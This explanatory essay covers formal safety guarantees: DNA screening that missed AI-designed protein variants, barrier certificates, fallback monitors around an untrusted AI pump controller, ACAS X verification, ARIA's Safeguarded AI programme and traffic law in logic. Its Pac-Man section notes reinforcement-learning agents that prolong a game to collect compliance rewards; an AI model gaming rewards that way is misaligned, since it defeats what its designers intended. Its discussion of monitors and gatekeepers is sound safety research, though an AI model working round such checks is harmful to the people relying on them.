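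A list of known threats can miss variants designed by AI. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening software would recognise AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. After developers updated the software, it still missed about 3%.

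Suppose a synthesizer had come with a proof that it never made anything its screening software had rejected. That proof would have been valid both before and after the update, even though the update greatly changed what the machine would refuse. People found the weakness by testing, which advocates of guaranteed safety consider insufficient evidence on its own.

The 3% figure can't serve as the bound on risk that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody knows how many of the variants would work as the original proteins do. The figure is also an average over the designs the researchers happened to test, whereas a bound would have to hold for sequences an adversary chose deliberately. Some of the same researchers later tested function in the laboratory, using harmless stand-ins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe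 Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the design tools of that time could not reliably preserve a protein's activity while avoiding detection. It also found that testing what a sequence does takes considerable time, skill and money, so no company could do it for every order.

The updated software has since held up fairly well in further tests, but *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) still calls for urgent work on other approaches. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert identified the deeper problem as predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet. That would mean moving from the list specification to the function specification.

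Google DeepMind has tried to get around this with SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as an early demonstration of hiding watermarks in AI-generated proteins without impairing how the proteins work. A program can check for a watermark without any theory of biology. But the watermark is evidence of where a design came from, and a DNA company would still have to decide whether it trusts designs from that source.

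### A required gatekeeper, tested but not proved

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening that comes close to Omohundro's gatekeeper. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the main rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more letters to a screening service verified by NIST, the US standards institute. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline.

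That last rule is a clear candidate for formal proof. It requires every synthesis of a sequence to follow a valid authorisation for that same sequence, and the proof would depend on the machine's software, its cryptography and its resistance to tampering. The policy relies on testing instead. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and its staff will try to defeat the screeners and suppliers. The policy is still stricter than the one it replaces. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier funding condition, which a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace. Under that framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

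The policy's coverage is limited for reasons unrelated to logic. It takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories or companies. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes several researchers on its weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly sold machines. She sees screening as one of many measures, along with vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

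Congress could extend the rules to everyone. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bipartisan bill that would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed FAI's open letter for mandatory screening, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers that want access to the US market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

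People working in the field set their targets as rates. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Dickson thought an estimated failure rate for a synthesis machine was much less interesting than a guarantee. But for a government deciding whether screening is worth its cost, going from patchy voluntary checks to rates like these would be a large improvement.

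Monrad and colleagues also want to keep some details of screening uncertain, so that an attacker can't tell which provider might let an order through. This conflicts with one of the main advantages that Dalrymple and colleagues claim for formal specifications, that outsiders can read and challenge them. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One statement she says people could verify independently is that nobody has flagged a given sequence as dangerous. A company could then show a regulator that an order had passed without disclosing the order or the list. But someone with access to the list would still have to judge whether it contained the right sequences.

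## Power grids and aircraft: guarantees that rest on a model of the physical world

Screening DNA by function would need a model of the cell that biologists don't have. Engineers do have good models of many machines, including aircraft and electrical networks, so supporters of guaranteed safe AI often suggest starting with those. The guarantee then concerns a physical event, such as two aircraft colliding.

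### A tank that cannot overflow

Such a guarantee starts from a state, a list of numbers describing the system at one moment. The dynamics are equations for how the state changes, given what the controller and the surroundings do. The forbidden region is the set of states the system must never enter, and the certificate is a function that shows why the system cannot reach them.

One example is a water tank that overflows above 100 litres. The state is the water level x, in litres. Water flows in at an unpredictable rate between 0 and 5 litres a minute, and a pump removes 8 litres a minute when it runs. At the start of each minute, the controller reads the level and runs the pump for that minute if x is at least 90.

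A suitable certificate is B(x) = 95 − x. It is negative everywhere in the forbidden region, and the proof has to show that if B is zero or more now, it will stay so. There are two cases:

- If x is below 90, the pump is off and the level rises by at most 5 litres, so it stays below 95.
- If x is between 90 and 95, the pump is on and the level falls by at least 8 − 5 = 3 litres.

A tank that starts at or below 95 litres therefore never overflows, however the inflow varies within its limits. Engineers call a function like B a barrier function.

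The proof depends on the limit of 5 litres a minute. The table shows what happens when the real inflow can be higher.

| Highest inflow per minute | Highest level after a minute with the pump off | Change per minute with the pump on, at the highest inflow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 litres | Just under 95 | −3 litres | The proof holds |
| 7 litres | Just under 97 | −1 litre | This proof fails, but B(x) = 97 − x works |
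| 9 litres | Just under 99 | +1 litre | The tank can overflow |

With an inflow of 9 litres a minute, a tank at 89 litres rises to 98 while the pump is off, then to 99 and 100, and overflows in the fourth minute. The original proof is still valid, but it describes a tank with a smaller inflow. At 7 litres a minute, the proof fails even though the tank is safe, so a failed proof can mean either that the system is dangerous or that someone chose the wrong certificate. Above 8 litres a minute, the pump cannot keep up, so no certificate exists.

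### Bounds, monitors and fallback controllers

The tank model is a sound over-approximation if the real inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute. It doesn't forecast the inflow. The bound is trustworthy if 5 litres is the most the inlet pipe can carry, but much less so if it is only the highest inflow on record. A higher bound is easier to trust, but it makes the tank harder to prove safe. The owner can raise the bound to 8 litres a minute with only a new certificate, but anything higher requires a bigger pump.

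A model that predicts well does not necessarily supply such bounds. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that an AI system may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Safety engineers also need to know how much less safe a particular vehicle becomes as visibility drops, and at what level of visibility it should stop driving. That requires a model of causes and operating limits, which learned world models usually leave out.

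A runtime monitor on the tank would compare each reading with what the model allows. It is useful only if a safe action is still available when the alarm goes off. When the level jumps from 89 to 98 in a minute, the reading shows that the bound of 5 is wrong. The pump then starts, but the level still rises by a litre a minute, so someone has two minutes to shut the inlet.

The same tank shows how to use a controller that nobody understands. Suppose an AI system schedules the pump to run when electricity is cheap. The original rule, which runs the pump at 90 litres or more, becomes the fallback. It can recover from any level up to 100, because the level falls whenever the pump is on. At 93 litres the AI may leave the pump off, since the level can reach at most 98 in the next minute. If the AI tries to leave it off at 97, the fallback takes over, because the level could reach 102. This check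 requires only arithmetic about the next minute and the proof about the fallback, so nobody needs to know how the AI makes its choices. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this design, known as the black-box simplex architecture.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a closely related design on a modified F-16 fighter jet. An aircraft's state has too many dimensions to compute the set of all recoverable states in advance, so their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state during flight. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would break no limit along the way and would end in a small set of states, such as level flight, where the backup controller can keep the jet indefinitely. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged when the jet is far from a limit. As it gets closer, Guardrails blends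 in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. Guardrails kept the jet within the limits every time. Fourteen scenarios are too few to show that the model is right in all conditions, and the system supervised people, although it is also meant to supervise AI. But the tests show that the method can run on a real aircraft while leaving the pilot in control most of the time. The limits concerned only the jet's own motion. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because the model must also include that aircraft's pilot.

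### The safe regions of ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the system large airliners now carry. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the current climb or descent. A near mid-air collision occurs when the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the forbidden region is shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's aircraft.

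ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave, gave near collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, and had a computer find the best advice for each situation. The table has about 648 billion entries, each for a combination of distance, speeds, heights and previous advice, so proving anything about it directly would be impractical.

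Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked around this by writing a separate model of an encounter, proving which advice is safe in which positions, and comparing the results with the table. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot who receives the advice starts to comply within a fixed delay, normally 5 seconds, then accelerates up or down at a rate of at least a quarter of gravitational acceleration until reaching the advised climb or descent rate.

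The delay greatly affects how far the aircraft climbs. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity, it reaches that rate in about 3 seconds and gains 39 feet. A pilot who reacts at once is about 211 feet higher after 10 seconds, but one who stays level for the first 5 seconds is only about 86 feet higher. If an intruder arrives at the original altitude at that moment, only the first pilot avoids a near collision.

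For each piece of advice, the team worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which no way of following the advice leads to a near collision. The pilot may climb faster than advised, so the proof covers infinitely many paths. The main theorem has the form:

If the encounter starts in the safe region for the current advice, and ACAS X changes its advice only when the new advice is safe too, no near collision ever occurs.

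The team proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem uses letters rather than numbers for the delays and accelerations, so it can be reused when the table changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still builds on it.

When two aircraft are head-on and too close, no advice can prevent a near collision. A system required to prevent every near collision would therefore have an impossible specification, like Smith's program when asked for two proper factors of 7. The theorem instead uses the safe regions to define a requirement that ACAS X could meet, so it doesn't guarantee that aircraft will never collide.

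### Fifteen billion counterexamples

With a 3-second delay, the table's advice at 97.7% of the points was either provably safe or had no provably safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the team could not prove the table's advice safe, although a provably safe alternative existed. These percentages do not measure how often ACAS X gives bad advice in flight, because the table's points are packed more densely around dangerous situations and most points represent situations that rarely occur.

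In one of the alarming counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continue, the first aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they pass 22 seconds later. But the table advises the first aircraft not to climb. It levels off after gaining 155 feet and passes only 67 feet above the intruder, so following the advice causes a near collision. The bad advice resulted largely from an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the designers set out to improve.

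In practice ACAS X would often correct its earlier advice. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a second theorem, under which advice counts as safe if a later instruction can still prevent a near collision. This is like allowing the AI to leave the pump off at 93 litres. Counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 900 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one, both aircraft are descending close together, and the table's advice to the lower one is to keep descending. No later advice can then separate them, although an immediate climb would have done so.

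The designers received these cases for use in stress tests. The ACAS X team's own simulations had independently revealed a similar case of harmful do-not-climb advice, so proof was not the only way to find such problems. Some counterexamples were false alarms, because the proved regions are deliberately conservative and exclude some safe situations.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They checked only the table's points, but ACAS X interpolates between those points in flight. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes for nearby ground and for coordination with other equipped aircraft. In 2015, they were discussing with the developers whether ACAS X could use the safe regions as a gatekeeper during flight, checking each piece of advice against them and replacing any that failed.

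A gatekeeper of this kind would not depend on where the advice came from. This could become useful if engineers replace the bulky tables with neural networks, as some prototypes in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) do.

### Other pilots, sensors and nuisance alerts

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the easiest to doubt, because its pilot is trying to avoid a collision too. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. They prove that from certain positions the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, even if the intruder makes the worst possible moves. They still assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a much more agile aircraft. This assumption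 is weaker than straight flight, but someone still has to decide whether real aircraft satisfy it.

The comparison with the table also assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that transponders report altitude in rounded steps, that estimates of an intruder's direction have persistent errors, and that some gliders carry no transponder at all. A proof can allow for sensor errors only if their size is bounded. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 2 litres, the pump may stay off until the real level is almost 92, and the proof works with a limit of 97 instead of 95. If the gauge can be wrong by 6 litres, the tank may overflow.

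Pilots don't always follow the advice, either. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A theorem about pilots who comply within 5 seconds doesn't cover that accident. According to Katz and colleagues, frequent unnecessary alerts also distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. The safe regions don't account for this, so a system that gave advice at every opportunity might look excellent in the model but make pilots less likely to obey when it mattered. The designers of ACAS X accepted some of the counterexamples for this reason, preferring to wait a moment before interrupting the pilot.

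Regulators have accepted ACAS X as an international standard after extensive validation. Katz and colleagues describe collision avoidance as the last of several layers of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. They cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it. TCAS has no proof like the one for ACAS X, so a system can be very valuable without a guarantee. The ACAS X proof added a precise list of doubtful advice and a statement of what pilots and aircraft must do for the remaining advice to be safe.

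### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to apply this approach to advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme's original plan, in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), followed that paper's design. AI would help experts write the model and specification, then train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. One sample specification required a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller would harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

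The programme had three parts, and Dalrymple aimed each at a common objection. The first would build the modelling language and proof checker, to answer the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, would produce a controller in simulation that had proved bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers. The third would put such a system into real use. Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds, and his candidates included grid balancing and supply chains.

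For a grid, the state might include the frequency of the current and the load on each line. The forbidden region would include any state where a line is overloaded or the frequency is too far from normal, and the disturbances would include the sudden loss of a power station.

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. By April 2025 nine teams were working on the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part.

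In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple gives the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner. ARIA decided to spend more on the modelling and proof tools, which any capable AI could use. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

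ARIA later moved the applications work to cybersecurity as well and dropped the planned second call for physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers ruled out. ARIA also saw cybersecurity as the area that most urgently needed tools with guarantees. Existing projects on physical systems would continue to their scheduled end.

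Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and verified software had already worked on the HACMS helicopter, and will move on to physical systems as the tools improve. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting Android code.

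None of these reasons is that a grid or supply chain turned out to be impossible to model, and grid balancing is still among the programme's stated goals. The new plan describes the design from the tank example, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified together. It also proposes that AI train neural networks to serve as certificates where nobody can write one by hand. But the change will probably delay a certified controller for a working grid, which would have been the strongest evidence against Dickson's doubts about physical systems.

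### What the grid and supply-chain teams have produced

The Oxford grid project is about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a central operator to control one by one. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that AI agents that learn to cooperate could do this, but that grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees. The team has developed a method for training large numbers of these agents that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. It has also demonstrated that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency by adjusting the power their processors use. Both results are about control, and the team reports no safety certificate for either.

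The supply-chain team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), HASH founder Dei Vilkinsons says that company data are often messy and leave out the decisions that determine how a supply chain really works. A process that appears to have 10 steps may have 50, with 20 branches, and much of the knowledge about it exists only in experts' heads. HASH is running pilots with companies, but Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, still describes probabilistic proofs of safety as something HASH hopes to provide.

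Ammann earlier listed supply chains among the well-understood domains that suit the guaranteed approach, but HASH's experience suggests this was too optimistic. The ACAS X researchers could describe an encounter with seven quantities that the system's designers had already chosen. HASH has to learn from the people who run a supply chain which quantities matter before anyone can bound them.

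## Driving by the rules: traffic law in deontic and temporal logic

Specification writers have a better starting point in road traffic than in supply chains, because legislators have already written down how drivers must behave and courts have spent decades interpreting those rules. If engineers could turn the rules into a formal specification, a checker could test a self-driving car's plans against the law.

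Unlike the specifications in the earlier cases, legal rules describe what ought to happen, not what does happen. The specification "the tank never overflows" is false once the tank has overflowed, but the rule "drivers must not collide" remains in force when a driver breaks it, and the law then adds new duties, such as stopping at the scene. Legal rules also have exceptions, and some rules conflict with each other.

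### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, writes Op for "p is obligatory". Permission and prohibition follow from that one symbol:

- Pp, "p is permissible", means ¬O¬p: there is no obligation to avoid p.
- Fp, a prohibition of p, means O¬p: there is an obligation to avoid p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the most studied version, standard deontic logic, which adds two main principles to ordinary logic. Under principle K, if O(p → q) and Op hold, so does Oq. Under principle D, if Op holds, O¬p does not, so obligations never contradict each other. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which is mostly a technical convenience. Logicians interpret Op as true if p happens in all the acceptable ways things could go.

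Alf Ross pointed out an odd consequence of this in 1941. If a driver stops at a red light in every acceptable case, then the driver also stops or speeds up in every acceptable case. So an obligation to stop implies an obligation to stop or speed up, and a driver who races through the light fulfills the second obligation. Some logicians think the inference is valid and only sounds strange, while others have built logics without it. It does no harm in a machine that must satisfy all its obligations at once, because speeding up still violates the obligation to stop. But it would be a fault in a system that gave credit for each obligation it met.

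### A driver who has collided

Roderick Chisholm published a more damaging puzzle in 1963 about contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone has broken another obligation. A driving version is set on a motorway, where the law normally forbids stopping. Let c mean that the driver collides and s that the driver stops.

1. The driver ought not to collide: O¬c.
2. It ought to be that if the driver doesn't collide, the driver doesn't stop: O(¬c → ¬s).
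3. If the driver collides, the driver ought to stop: c → Os.
4. The driver collides: c.

All four sentences can be true together. But K applied to lines 1 and 2 gives O¬s, an obligation not to stop, while lines 3 and 4 give Os, an obligation to stop. Principle D rules out having both, so standard deontic logic treats a description of an ordinary accident as a contradiction. This is serious in a specification because anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker would accept a proof that the car may drive away.

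Rewriting the sentences doesn't solve the problem. If line 3 becomes O(c → s), it follows from line 1 alone, since a driver who never collides satisfies any rule about what to do after colliding. Line 1 also implies O(c → ¬s) for the same reason, which would have the driver leave the scene. If line 2 becomes ¬c → O¬s, it follows from line 4 and adds nothing. Giving up principle D doesn't help either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, a single conflict then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The logic would also still require the driver both to avoid the collision and to stop because of it.

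One repair introduces a new symbol, O(s | c), for an obligation to do s given c. Its meaning comes from a ranking of situations:

| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| Best | No collision, the driver continues |
| Second | No collision, the driver stops |
| Third | Collision, the driver stops |
| Worst | Collision, the driver continues |

O(s | c) is true if the driver stops in the best situation that includes a collision, which here is the third. O¬c is true because the best situation overall has no collision. Both hold without contradiction.

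The logic must also specify when a conditional obligation becomes an actual one. If the condition only had to be true at some point, a car that was going to run a red light would acquire a duty to run it slowly, even though it could still stop. The original example in philosophy is a man who is going to murder his mother and so ought to murder her gently. A common answer is that the condition must be settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Before the impact, the car must avoid colliding. After it, only the last two situations remain open, and stopping is the better of them. This approach suits a machine, which has to choose its actions one moment at a time anyway.

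### Rules that give way to other rules

In defeasible logics, by contrast, a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Guido Governatori, one of the paper's co-authors, developed with others. This version has strict rules, which have no exceptions, defeasible rules, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A priority relation determines which rule prevails when rules conflict.

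The Dutch rule on keeping right makes a good example. The legal scholar and computer scientist Henry Prakken uses it in a study of Dutch traffic law, *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. In defeasible form, the rule and two of its exceptions look like this:

- Rule A (defeasible): if the car is on a public road, it must keep right.
- Rule B (defeater): if the car is in a motorway traffic jam, block the duty to keep right.
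- Rule C (defeasible): if a police officer directs the car to the left, it must not keep right.
- Priority: C beats A.

To prove an obligation, the prover must find a rule for it whose condition is met, then show that each opposing rule either has an unmet condition or is overridden by a stronger rule. On an empty road, only A applies, so the car must keep right. In a jam, B also applies and no rule overrides it, so the car no longer has to keep right and may choose its lane. If an officer waves the car left, C applies and overrides A, so the car must move left.

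The collision needs only two such rules. One forbids stopping on a motorway, and a stronger one requires a driver to stop after a collision. The prover derives that the car must stop. It also keeps both the obligation not to collide and the fact that the car collided. Together these record a violation without making the rules inconsistent.

Adding an exception requires only a new rule and a priority, and the old rules stay unchanged. Prakken considers this part of the problem essentially solved, but notes that it's hard to trace a design choice to a particular article of law when the outcome depends on priorities among several. To make this easier, he suggests that software translate the rules into a longer version in which each rule lists its exceptions. Bhuiyan wrote Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic and tested them on simulated manoeuvres, according to *Advising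 Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022).

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used the same logic to control a learning agent in the video game Pac-Man. The agent learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions and repeats those that earn points, such as eating ghosts. They added a supervisor that enforces a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts.

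At each step, the supervisor turns the state of the game into a list of facts, and a theorem prover works out which moves the norms allow. The agent then takes the allowed move it rates highest. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the least bad move and logs the violation. The norms stay outside the neural network or score table, so people can change them without retraining the agent.

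The 2022 tests also covered a "vegetarian" Pac-Man that may eat only one of the ghosts, norms that made the game harder to win, explicit permissions, and a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues report that the method worked, though some violations still occurred. They used the log to find out why and wrote further norms to prevent those violations.

One weakness of the supervisor is that it checks only the next move. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may choose a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. A vegan Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts, could legally enter a corridor and then find an edible ghost at each end. Similarly, a car that is legally close to a lorry may have no legal option a moment later. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that the supervisor needs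 no model of its environment. This makes it easy to install but unable to predict such situations.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) instead trains the agent to look ahead. It describes each violation in temporal logic and subtracts points whenever one occurs during training. It penalises violations because agents rewarded for compliance may prolong the game to collect more rewards. It also avoids a strict ranking of norms, under which an agent may ignore its task and every lesser norm to slightly reduce a tiny risk of breaking the top one, much as a car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would never drive. The penalties discourage violations but do not prove that the agent will comply.

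### An overtaking rule in temporal logic

Researchers also usually formalize traffic rules in temporal logic, since many of the rules concern sequences of events. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They extracted each rule from statutes, court decisions and legal advice, restated it in precise ordinary language that lawyers could review, defined its terms mathematically, and combined them into a formula.

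Their rule against passing on the right reads:

G(L ∧ V → (Q ∧ S) ∨ B ∨ (R ∧ ¬Q))

G means "at all times". L means that another vehicle is to the left of the car, and V that the car is faster than it. The right-hand side lists the exceptions:

- Q ∧ S: the other vehicle is in a queue, slow traffic or congestion, and the car is only slightly faster.
- B: a broad lane marking separates the two.
- R ∧ ¬Q: the car is on an access ramp and the other vehicle is on the main carriageway, in traffic that is flowing freely.

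German law does not exactly define "slightly faster", so the team set it at less than 20 km/h faster. A vehicle counts as queued if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 60 km/h or less. If the vehicle on the left is doing 50, the car may pass it at 65 when three vehicles ahead are slow enough, but if one of those three speeds up to 61, passing at that speed becomes a violation. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that the law is vague partly because courts must judge cases with little evidence, whereas an autonomous car records everything around it.

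They tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 99% obeyed the rule on passing, 78% kept to the speed limits and 63% kept a safe distance. Only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. No vehicle stopped or reversed, so the perfect scores on those rules show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

A monitor of this kind can show that a recorded or planned path satisfies the formulas, if the map, positions and speeds are right, but not that the formulas match the law. The low score could mean that most drivers break the law or that the formulas are stricter than a court would be, and the recordings alone can't show which. The group later treated junctions the same way in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

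### How far is a safe distance?

Drivers broke the rule on following distance more often than any other. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology maker Mobileye, included a formula for this distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

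The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes at no less than some minimum rate. The required gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

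Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31 metres before braking and reaches 32 m/s, while the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop, so the gap must be 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. The table gives the gap for other values, and the number of cars a lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

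| Rear car's minimum braking | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 102.75 m | About 1,000 |
| 6 m/s² | 60.1 m | About 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 38.75 m | About 2,470 |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the formula's safety in KeYmaera X, a successor to the prover used for ACAS X. But the theorem holds for every value of b, so it gives no reason to prefer one. If a manufacturer assumes b is 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, the rear car in the worst case hits the stationary front car at about 66 km/h. Assuming 4 everywhere avoids that crash but cuts the road's capacity by two-fifths, and other drivers will probably pull into the longer gaps. Someone has to decide how rare a failure must be to be acceptable, and measurements of brakes and tyres can inform that decision but can't settle it.

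Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking for both cars, which gives a gap of only about 11 metres at the same speed. That could suit an automated car with excellent brakes, but it is a tenth of the longest distance in the table, though both distances are meant to satisfy the same duty.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as a social norm for this reason. It distinguishes assertive driving, which a society permits, from aggressive driving, which it doesn't. The promise of no accidents also depends on every car following the rules, because a car that keeps its distance perfectly can still be hit from behind.

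### Why lawful driving resists encoding

Prakken thinks traffic law is easier to formalize than most law because its rules are fairly few, change slowly, mostly have a clear if-then form and rarely refer to anyone's state of mind. His doubts are about what the rules leave open.

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic, and it overrides the detailed rules. A driver who follows every specific rule can therefore still break the law, and no list of exceptions is ever complete. Other rules depend on what is reasonable. For example, a driver must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that they cannot reasonably stop. Tax and benefit statutes have the same open texture. A formula can include "causes danger" as a term, but another part of the system must then recognise danger.

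Liability law adds further demands. Dutch courts nearly always hold a driver liable for hitting a cyclist or pedestrian, and expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam. Prakken considers such cases too few and too varied for a program to derive reliable driving rules from them. He also stresses how much a car must recognise before it can apply any rule, such as a funeral procession, which drivers may not cut through, or a police officer's gesture. His examples of what cars failed to recognise date from 2014 and are a poor guide to current cars, but a proof about the rules still depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly.

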